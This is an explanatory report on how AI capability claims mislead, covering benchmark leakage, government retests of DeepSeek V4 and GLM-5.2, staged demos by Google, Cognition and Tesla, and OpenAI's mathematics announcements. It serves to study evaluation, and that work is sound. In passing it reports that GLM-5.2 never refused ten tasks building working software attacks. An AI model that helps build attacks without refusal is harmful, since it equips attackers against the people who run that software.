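If f is the audit's 16.4%, a model that can really solve 70% of the tasks scores about 59% with no answers memorised. If it has memorised 28% of the answers, it scores 70%, which matches its real ability only by coincidence. A later model with the same ability but more memorised answers would look more dangerous, and one trained on carefully filtered data would look safer.

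Tests of hacking ability can have the same problem. Many use challenges from public competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. Contestants often publish their solutions afterwards, and a model that has memorized a solution can pass without being able to find a flaw in unfamiliar software. Published science questions, which some developers use to judge whether a model could help make a weapon, can also leak. Conversely, a challenge that doesn't run properly or a wrong answer key makes a capable model look harmless.

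How much a leak matters depends on the danger being tested. If the worry is that a model could walk a novice through a known attack, memorised instructions are part of the danger, and a tester shouldn't discount them. Memorising which multiple-choice option is correct, however, doesn't help anyone carry out an attack. Leaks are most misleading when a developer wants to know whether a model can do something new, such as find an undiscovered software flaw or design a novel weapon.

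These results affect what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If leaked questions inflated a model's score enough to trigger such safeguards, its users would face needless restrictions until someone retested it, and the warning might later look like a false alarm. A faulty test that hid a real ability could lead a company to release a dangerous model without those safeguards, and the company could not take the model back if it had published it for download.

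## DeepSeek V4: a government institute repeats a developer's tests

A developer can also make a model look better by choosing which benchmarks to report. In spring 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published scores that put its new model, V4 Pro, about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, ran its own tests in April. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was by then eight months old.

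The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores. Both sets of scores may be accurate, because DeepSeek and CAISI relied on different tests.

### What CAISI ran

V4 is an open-weight model, so CAISI downloaded it and ran it on its own cloud servers, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. A mistake in the set-up can make a good model look bad, so CAISI also repeated a test DeepSeek had run, GPQA Diamond, and got the result DeepSeek had reported.

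That check makes a faulty server unlikely. It is less reassuring about the tests in which V4 worked as an agent, because GPQA consists of plain questions and needs no tools. CAISI ran every model through the same standard agent software with the same budget. This is fair in one sense, but Epoch AI found that changing the agent software can shift a coding score by up to 15%, so CAISI's choice may have suited some models better than others.

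CAISI committed in advance to nine benchmarks in five domains, so it could not pick them by their results. Two of the benchmarks were held out. One was PortBench, CAISI's own private test, in which an agent rewrites a command-line tool (a program operated by typing commands) in another programming language. The other was a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, which calls it "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen it.

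| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
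| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| CAISI's overall rating | All five | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4's hacking score is partly an estimate, since CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges and inferred the rest.

Most of V4's shortfall comes from three benchmarks. It trailed GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, by an average of 35 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and by an average of 4 points on the other six. CAISI says DeepSeek's report did not include those three. A launch post with accurate results for only the other six would suggest that the two models were almost equal.

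A developer can make its model look closer to the best by favouring tests that have become too easy to separate the leading models. All four models in the table scored at least 90% on all three mathematics contests, which leaves little room for a gap. The gain from choosing tests this way doesn't depend on luck, unlike some of the gain from entering 27 variants on a leaderboard.

The size of V4's gap to GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the choice of software test. V4 was 7 points behind on SWE-bench Verified, which has leaked answers and faulty tasks, and 34 points behind on PortBench. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, gives standard errors for these scores. They imply a standard error of about 3 points for the SWE-bench gap and 6 for the PortBench gap. The SWE-bench gap is therefore only just larger than chance could produce, while the PortBench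 gap is far larger.

### From scores to months

To combine the results, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Each model i has an ability, θ, and each task j has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P(i solves j) = 1 / (1 + e^(δj − θi))

This is the formula Arena uses for its ratings, with a task in place of the rival chatbot. CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones, and gave each of the five domains equal weight.

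On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5 is rated 460 points above V4, so its odds on any given task are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, a success rate of 12.5/13.5, or about 93%. CAISI later described the scale as ten times the odds for 400 points, which raises the multiple to about 14 but still gives a success rate of about 93%. Each rating has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, GPT-5.5's success rate is between about 91% and 94%.

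DeepSeek's scores put V4 level with Opus 4.6, but CAISI rated Opus 199 points higher. Opus would solve the same task about 75% of the time.

These percentages apply to a single task, not to a whole benchmark on which V4 scores about half. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, well short of 93%. A benchmark usually includes some tasks that both models solve easily and some that neither can solve, which brings their average scores closer together.

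CAISI then plotted the ratings against release dates and found that the best American models had tended to reach a given level about eight months before the best Chinese ones. But V4's results varied widely by domain. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests, so it showed no lag behind Opus there. The eight-month figure also depends on giving the domains equal weight. Only one of the nine benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2, covered abstract reasoning, and it was one of V4's worst results. CAISI had dropped both the test and the domain by July, but did not publish a new lag for V4 without them.

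### What the gap says about DeepSeek

The difference between two months and eight does not prove that DeepSeek deceived anyone. DeepSeek could not have reported a PortBench score, because CAISI keeps the test private. CAISI confirmed the one DeepSeek score it says it tried to reproduce. Developers, including American ones, normally choose which benchmark results to publish.

The drop in V4's score from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench also doesn't show that DeepSeek trained on leaked answers. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, dropped from 73% to 41%, almost exactly as far as V4. PortBench seems to be a harder test that separates strong models from weaker ones. This comparison doesn't rule out contamination, because OpenAI's models had seen some SWE-bench answers too, but V4's pattern of scores needs no special explanation.

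By the test that Salaudeen and colleagues propose, DeepSeek's scores support the claim that V4 was competitive on the benchmarks in its report, but not the claim that it was two months behind the leading models in general.

### Objections to CAISI's result

Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench for the kind of faults that OpenAI's reviewers found in SWE-bench Verified. In May CAISI promised to publish a detailed description later, but its July report added only a short account of the scoring, which uses the highest share of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes. The best reply to this concern is that V4 fell almost as far behind on ARC-AGI-2, which a separate foundation built, and slightly further behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI's July report describes as public. Anyone with enough computing power can download V4 and run it on the public test.

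Chinese models don't always do worse on private tests. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models trained on the outputs of American ones (a practice called distillation) only appear comparable "on select benchmarks". Dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (2026), a blog post by security practitioners, disputes this. It reports a private test in which models had to find and exploit flaws the practitioners had already discovered, including one at a major American bank. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did better than Opus 4.6. The test covers only one skill, and outsiders can't check it, just as they can't check PortBench.

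CAISI's cost comparison is open to a different criticism, which doesn't affect the capability ratings. CAISI compared V4 with only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding those that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. It also counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the money a customer spends on failed attempts. The comparison is therefore little help in judging whether V4 is better value than a stronger, more expensive model. But CAISI explained its filters, and the result favoured DeepSeek. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks compared, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

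The most obvious worry is that CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese rival. In September 2025, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced a study of earlier DeepSeek models. The announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The centre has since changed its name. Its duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include assessing "adversary" systems and trying to ensure American dominance of international standards. That mandate gives the agency a motive to find fault with Chinese models.

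Groups with less at stake have reached similar figures, though. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Epoch AI is a private research group and measures capability in its own way. The agreement makes it unlikely that CAISI invented the lag, although a multi-year average can't confirm the exact figure for V4.

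American officials can also have reasons to stress how strong Chinese models are. In a November report written jointly with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity. The committees used this to argue for new measures against those models, and cited a NIST finding as evidence. A government that wants to discourage the use of Chinese AI can therefore use either a low score or a high one to support its case, which makes the direction of any bias harder to predict.

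### GLM-5.2 and later models

In its July assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI compared the developer's claims with its own findings. Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed its coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but rejected the comparison with Claude because GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below even the older Opus 4.6.

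In this case, Z.ai's claim looks doubtful even without the private benchmark, because GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87% when CAISI ran the public test SWE-bench Verified. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

CAISI also took care not to handicap the model. It reproduced Z.ai's results on two tests and used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics benchmarks. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower, a larger difference than most gaps between models on those tests.

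More importantly for safety, Z.ai had reported no results on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards against misuse. CAISI tested all three. It found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, so the model was closer to the frontier in hacking than it was overall. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found it level with Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, but only level with the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks, and estimated the lag at four to seven months.

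The two governments then jointly tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders. The agencies based their overall hacking rating for Kimi K3 on one benchmark, ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one, so a difference of a few points on this benchmark means little.

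Z.ai did report an ExploitBench result for its next model, released in August. In *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that it followed the benchmark's official settings and gave the model credit for every capability it achieved in any of three "revisions" of a task. This scoring can raise a result considerably. If the revisions amount to independent attempts, a model that achieves a capability 30% of the time will get credit for it about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). A buyer comparing Z.ai's figure with a government's would need to know whether both tests used the same scoring method.

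Outside testers still found a large improvement. According to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code. The House committees reported that NIST had identified Z.ai's newest model as the most capable open-weight model for hacking released so far.

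## Staged demonstrations: Gemini, Devin and Tesla

CAISI could check DeepSeek's and Z.ai's claims about their models by running the same tests. A promotional video has no score to reproduce, so outsiders can judge it only if they find out how the company made it. For well-known videos by Google, Cognition and Tesla, that took two days, four weeks and about five years, respectively.

### Gemini: still pictures and a hint

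Google introduced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 with a video called *Hands-on with Gemini*. In the video, a person draws, gestures and does tricks at a table while talking with Gemini, which appears to watch and reply aloud without delay.

Deseret News (2023) reported that Google told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson it had made the film by showing Gemini still frames from the footage and typing the prompts. The conversation in the film never took place, and the voice viewers heard was reading those prompts aloud.

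Google had explained much of this on launch day in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a blog post by one of its creative directors that reproduced many of the prompts. In the film, Gemini appears to recognise rock, paper, scissors by watching a hand. In the post, the team shows it the three hand positions together and asks what the person is doing, adding "Hint: it's a game." Shown only the fist, Gemini had described someone knocking on a wooden door. Chen didn't include an answer to the three positions without the hint, so readers can't tell how much the hint helped.

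Before a trick with a ball hidden under one of three cups, the team gave Gemini two worked examples that spelled out the swap and the ball's new position. Chen acknowledged that Gemini sometimes failed the trick, especially when both swapped cups were empty. SiliconANGLE (2023) pointed out that Gemini had also received detailed instructions and a sample round for the game it seems to invent in the film after seeing a map and a rubber duck.

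The film opened with the caption "Sequences shortened throughout". According to the law firm Kelley Drye, Google disclosed in a note below the film, hidden until the viewer clicked "more", that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. Neither notice mentioned still pictures or typed prompts. To learn about those, a viewer had to follow a link in the description to the blog post.

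Google vice president Sissie Hsiao told a conference five days after the launch that "the video is completely real," according to Fortune (2023). Hsiao argued that the prompts and responses were genuine and that the film had disclosed the cuts. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, made the same defence. This defence is partly right, and The Decoder (2023) accepted that Gemini had the underlying abilities, which OpenAI's GPT-4 had already shown. But cutting a hint makes the task look harder than it was, and viewers couldn't tell that from the word "shortened". Answering typed questions about chosen stills is also much easier than following live video, which is what the film appeared to show.

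The National Advertising Division later asked whether the film accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how fast. The division is part of the advertising industry's self-regulatory system and does not enforce the laws on deceptive advertising. According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024), Google agreed in September 2024 to remove the film from search results but could keep showing it beside the blog post. The division closed the inquiry without judging the claims. The remedy suits the problem, since viewers now find the film next to its explanation, but it came nine months after the launch.

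### Devin: part of a freelance job

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, a coding agent. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), the launch post, said the company had tried giving Devin "real jobs on Upwork", a website for freelancers, "and it could do those too!" In the accompanying video, Devin writes and debugs code to run an image-recognition model, then compiles a report. Cognition's description of the video invited people to watch Devin "make money taking on messy Upwork tasks".

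Four weeks later Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs (2024), went through the film frame by frame. Brown found that it didn't show Devin finishing the job or earning anything.

The client had asked for an estimate and detailed instructions for running some existing models on a rented Amazon server. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* quotes the advertisement and reports that Cognition gave Devin only the advertisement's first sentence, about running the models, and told it to "figure it out". The prompt therefore omitted the request for instructions. The client also posted a video, titled "Devin didn't solve my computer vision project".

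Devin's debugging was also less impressive than it looked. The errors it fixed were in a file it had written itself, and Brown said that a single command from the project's instructions would have been enough. Brown reproduced Devin's results in about 36 minutes and estimated that Devin had needed at least six hours, perhaps more than a day. The comparison is a little unfair, because Brown had already studied the task, and a customer may not mind a slow agent that works unattended. But a customer would want to know how long the run took.

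80 Level's article includes no reply from Cognition. Brown called the claim a lie, but the video can't show whether Cognition believed it. Wu wrote of "jobs" in the plural, so Cognition may have had better examples, but it chose to publish this one.

Staff at Answer.AI, a research company, tested Devin more fully by using it for a month. By then Cognition was selling it to engineering teams from $500 a month, according to Futurism. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) described 20 tasks from their own work. In the first two, which both succeeded, Devin moved data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human help, and built a tool for checking the past positions of planets for a user who gave all the instructions by phone. Only one of the other 18 tasks succeeded, for a total of 3 successes, 14 failures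 and 3 inconclusive results.

Some of the failures wasted a lot of time. One team member spent several hours on a feature with Devin, then gave up and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes. Devin also spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way the hosting service didn't support. Husain and colleagues found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, so a user couldn't choose only suitable tasks for Devin.

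Three successes in 20 is 15%, but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. The tasks may also have been unusually hard for Devin, since at least three of the failures involved nbdev, a programming tool that the team relies on and Devin never learned to use.

Customers could have learned more about Devin's reliability from one test result in Cognition's launch post than from the film. Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of the original version of SWE-bench, a coding test. This was a large advance on the previous best of 1.96%, but Devin still failed about six times in seven. The close match with Answer.AI's 15% is partly luck, since the tasks were different and the product had changed.

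### Tesla: a mapped route

Tesla released its film in October 2016. *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?* (Carpenter, 2023) describes nearly four minutes in which a car drives itself through side streets, along a highway and into a car park, while the man in the driver's seat never takes the wheel. An opening message said he was "only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

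In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described the filming under oath in a lawsuit brought against the company by the family of Walter Huang, who died in a Tesla in 2018. *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says that Musk had asked for the demonstration and that the team made a 3D map of the route beforehand, from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers had to take over during test runs, and a car crashed into a fence while the team was trying to show it parking with nobody inside.

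Asked whether the film showed what a Tesla on sale at the time could do, Elluswamy answered, "It does not." He said it was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system". That would have been reasonable for a film labelled as a prototype, but Tesla did not label it as one. The company did warn owners to keep their hands on the wheel, but it did not disclose the mapping or the crash. The New York Times reported the mapping and the crash in 2021, citing anonymous sources, and Elluswamy was the first employee to confirm how Tesla had made the film.

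Reporters used Google's blog post to work out within two days how the company had made its Gemini demonstration. Brown could compare Cognition's Devin video with a public job advertisement and public code. Tesla had published nothing comparable, so the facts about its demonstration came out through leaks and a lawsuit.

### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla over the names of its products. An administrative judge heard the case over five days in 2025 and concluded that Tesla had broken state law by marketing its cars with the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The department adopted that conclusion on 16 December (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

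According to Electrek (2026), the judge found that the Autopilot name continued an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". This was a finding of intent, which nobody made about Google or Cognition. Tesla had argued that the department had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016. It was fair to complain that the regulator was slow, but the delay has no bearing on whether the names misled drivers.

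The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The department permanently shelved the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to correct its use of "Autopilot". Bloomberg's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) reported that the sales suspension would not begin for 90 days, to give Tesla time to appeal or comply.

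Tesla complied. Electrek reports that in January 2026 the company dropped the Autopilot name, which it had used for more than eleven years, across the United States and Canada. Tesla had already changed how it used "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. On 17 February, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla would keep its licences, and the suspension never took effect.

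### What one success can prove

An honest video shows that a system did something at least once under the filmed conditions. Sometimes that is enough. For example, if an agent breaks into a well-defended network without help, the network's owner has a problem however many attempts it took. But a customer deciding whether to buy a coding agent also needs to know how often it works, what it costs and how much help it needs, which a video of one success can't show.

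If an agent succeeds at 15% of its tasks, as Devin did in Answer.AI's tests, a company that films ten independent attempts has an 80% chance of getting at least one success to publish (1 − 0.85^10). Choosing an easy task improves those odds.

Announcing the task in advance and publishing every attempt would prevent this selection, but a single success would still prove little, because even an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could produce one. Ten successes in a row would be much better evidence, because an agent with a success rate below 74% would manage that less than 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

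A company could make a film far more informative by publishing a few facts with it:

- the exact prompts, including hints, worked examples and anything the editors cut
- how it chose the task, how many attempts it made and how many succeeded
- what people did during the run, and what they prepared for this task in particular
- how long the run took and what it cost
- whether customers can use the same version
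- the full request, and who judged that the result met it

Google published many of its prompts, but where few viewers would look. Chen admitted that the cup trick sometimes failed but did not say how often. Printing the client's whole advertisement beside Devin's output would have shown that the two did not match. To present its film accurately, Tesla would have had to admit that no customer could buy a car that drove like the one shown.

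### When the ability arrives later

By 2026 coding agents could do much of what the Devin video claimed. GPT-5.5's result on PortBench, CAISI's private test, is better evidence of this than the high scores on SWE-bench Verified. Devin has improved too. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, announced that he had used it to develop and run software that factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a set of code-breaking challenges. It was the largest number in the set that anyone had publicly factored by then.

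This progress doesn't make the 2024 claim accurate, because customers needed to know what Devin could do at the time they paid for it. Husain and colleagues lost hours to tasks that it couldn't finish. A company can also benefit from a premature claim before anyone corrects it. According to press reports, investors were discussing a deal that would value Cognition at up to $2 billion by the end of March 2024, before Brown's criticism appeared on 9 April. The film wasn't the only attraction, since Devin's benchmark result was also far ahead of those of earlier systems.

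Later progress can also make sound criticism look foolish. Brown objected to the film partly because it had persuaded people without technical knowledge that AI might soon replace programmers. 80 Level concluded from the affair that human engineers would not be out of work soon. The film's faults were good evidence about Devin in early 2024 but poor evidence about the agents of 2026. Anyone who treated the debunking as a forecast would have been badly prepared for those agents, and might have dismissed an accurate demonstration because it resembled the film.

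A driver who believes too early that a car can manage alone may stop watching the road, which can be physically dangerous. Nothing in Elluswamy's reported testimony links the film to Huang's death. Federal investigators concluded that Huang's distraction and Autopilot's limitations had probably caused the crash, and that Tesla's poor monitoring of driver attention had contributed. In February 2026, more than nine years after the film, the system Tesla sold as "Full Self-Driving" still required a driver to supervise it.

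## OpenAI's mathematics claims, from FrontierMath to machine-checked proofs

Coding agents took about two years to do what the Devin film showed. In mathematics, OpenAI went from an embarrassing overclaim in October 2025 to a historic result in May 2026. The company had also promoted a misleading score in December 2024, so mathematicians had reason to doubt the May announcement. They accepted the result because they could check it themselves.

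### A record on a test that OpenAI owned

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of 300 mathematics questions. They range from upper-undergraduate level to problems that challenge even winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had scored 25.2%. The previous best was 2.0%, The Decoder reported.

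OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see most of the questions and answers, although at least one news article had said that AI companies couldn't train on the questions because they were unpublished. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only around the time of the o3 announcement. It did not explain OpenAI's access until January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained in a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the questions, and many had not known who was paying.

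Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI owned all 300 questions and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor, but the contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was funding the work.

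Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and described the 50 questions as an "unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set" that allowed independent checks. That description was too generous, because the set wasn't finished and nobody could have used it to check the December score. A forum post by bruce linked to a statement from Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer that the set did not exist yet.

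FrontierMath was therefore a held-out test for every developer except OpenAI, which announced the record. Outsiders had no way to rule out that OpenAI trained o3 on the questions, though this doesn't prove that it did.

### From 25% to 10%

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch AI published its own results, in which the released model scored only about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that matched Epoch AI's, according to a report carried by BusinessGhana. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said on the launch livestream that the higher figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning o3 had used a lot of computing power on each question.

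Epoch AI suggested that the gap might exist because OpenAI used better supporting software, more computing power or a different set of questions. Epoch AI had tested o3 on 290 questions, while an earlier version of the benchmark had 180.

If the larger set includes the smaller one, the change of questions can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 questions means about 45 correct answers, and those alone would be almost 16% of 290. In that case, at least some of the gap must have come from how OpenAI ran the model, or from differences between the December model and the released one.

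OpenAI's overclaim was therefore partly one of emphasis, because it had disclosed both scores but promoted the one that customers were unlikely to reproduce. Meta's Maverick announcement had a similar fault, since the tested system differed from the one people could use. Epoch AI's 10% result doesn't settle whether there was contamination, because OpenAI had access to most of those questions too.

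### Ten problems that others had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, and the British mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues about 1,000 of them on a website. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" there and made partial progress on eleven more.

Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

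Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

GPT-5's literature search was still useful, since finding an obscure solution in old papers can take a specialist a long time. But Weil had presented it as mathematical discovery. Checking the solutions would not have exposed the error, because the mathematics was right and only the claim that GPT-5 had solved the problems was false.

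OpenAI was more careful by February 2026, when it published a model's attempts at ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

### The unit distance problem

AI systems did start solving Erdős problems in early 2026, though many of those they solved were fairly easy. Bloom noticed that some mathematicians had begun to dismiss the whole collection as trivial. On 16 April he published a list of ten nontrivial problems from it, including the unit distance problem from 1946, which an internal OpenAI model solved about a month later.

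The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

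OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that δ can be 0.014. Doubling the number of points then multiplies the number of pairs by 2^1.014, or about 2.02. The gain is small, but it persists however many points there are, which the conjecture had ruled out.

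Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Most experts believed the conjecture. Few people had thought of using these number systems on this problem, though they were familiar tools in algebraic number theory.

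OpenAI had the proof checked before announcing it. Nine outside mathematicians published a shorter, verified version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They included Bloom, who had corrected Weil in October, and Daniel Litt, who recalled that Sellke and a colleague at OpenAI had asked for help checking the proof.

Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation." But he was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed a major new idea. Bloom thought the result taught mathematicians something new about the problem. He was less surprised after seeing that the construction extended Erdős's own, but neither his reservation nor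 Gowers's was about whether the result was correct.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the abilities behind the proof would also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. One geometry proof is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. Judged by the questions Salaudeen and colleagues propose, the proof supports a claim about research mathematics much better than a claim about research in general.

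### The October release

In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with proofs that a computer could check. OpenAI said each result cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that by 21 September a newer model had resolved more than 100 open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. It also announced that independent mathematicians would advise it on reviewing and publishing such results.

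The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. This time it also reported how many problems the model had tried, which was about 4,000 according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The same review says OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. In August, Willison had objected that readers could not work out such a rate.

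OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research at this level. The withdrawals amount to only 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but that figure covers only the fatal errors people found in a day, so it is a poor estimate of the total. None of the three had come with computer-checkable code.

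### What a proof checker verifies

About 45% of the October manuscripts came with some code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. An author writes the definitions, theorem statement and proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules. The kernel rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive the wording or reputable the author.

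In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says the main reason to use Lean is its library, Mathlib. Authors can build on Mathlib's large body of checked mathematics without writing every definition again.

Mathematicians used proof checkers to settle doubts about proofs before AI could write them. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tom Hales wanted to convince others that a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, was right, and Peter Scholze wanted to be sure of his own work.

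Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. The estimate assumes that a page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours and that a research page is 20 times harder. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. Cook's factor of 20 is a guess, but even if the total is ten times too high, people would still have needed 13,280 hours.

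Lean's kernel checks a proof of the statement in the code, but people still have to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog associated with the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean omits the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the resulting statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

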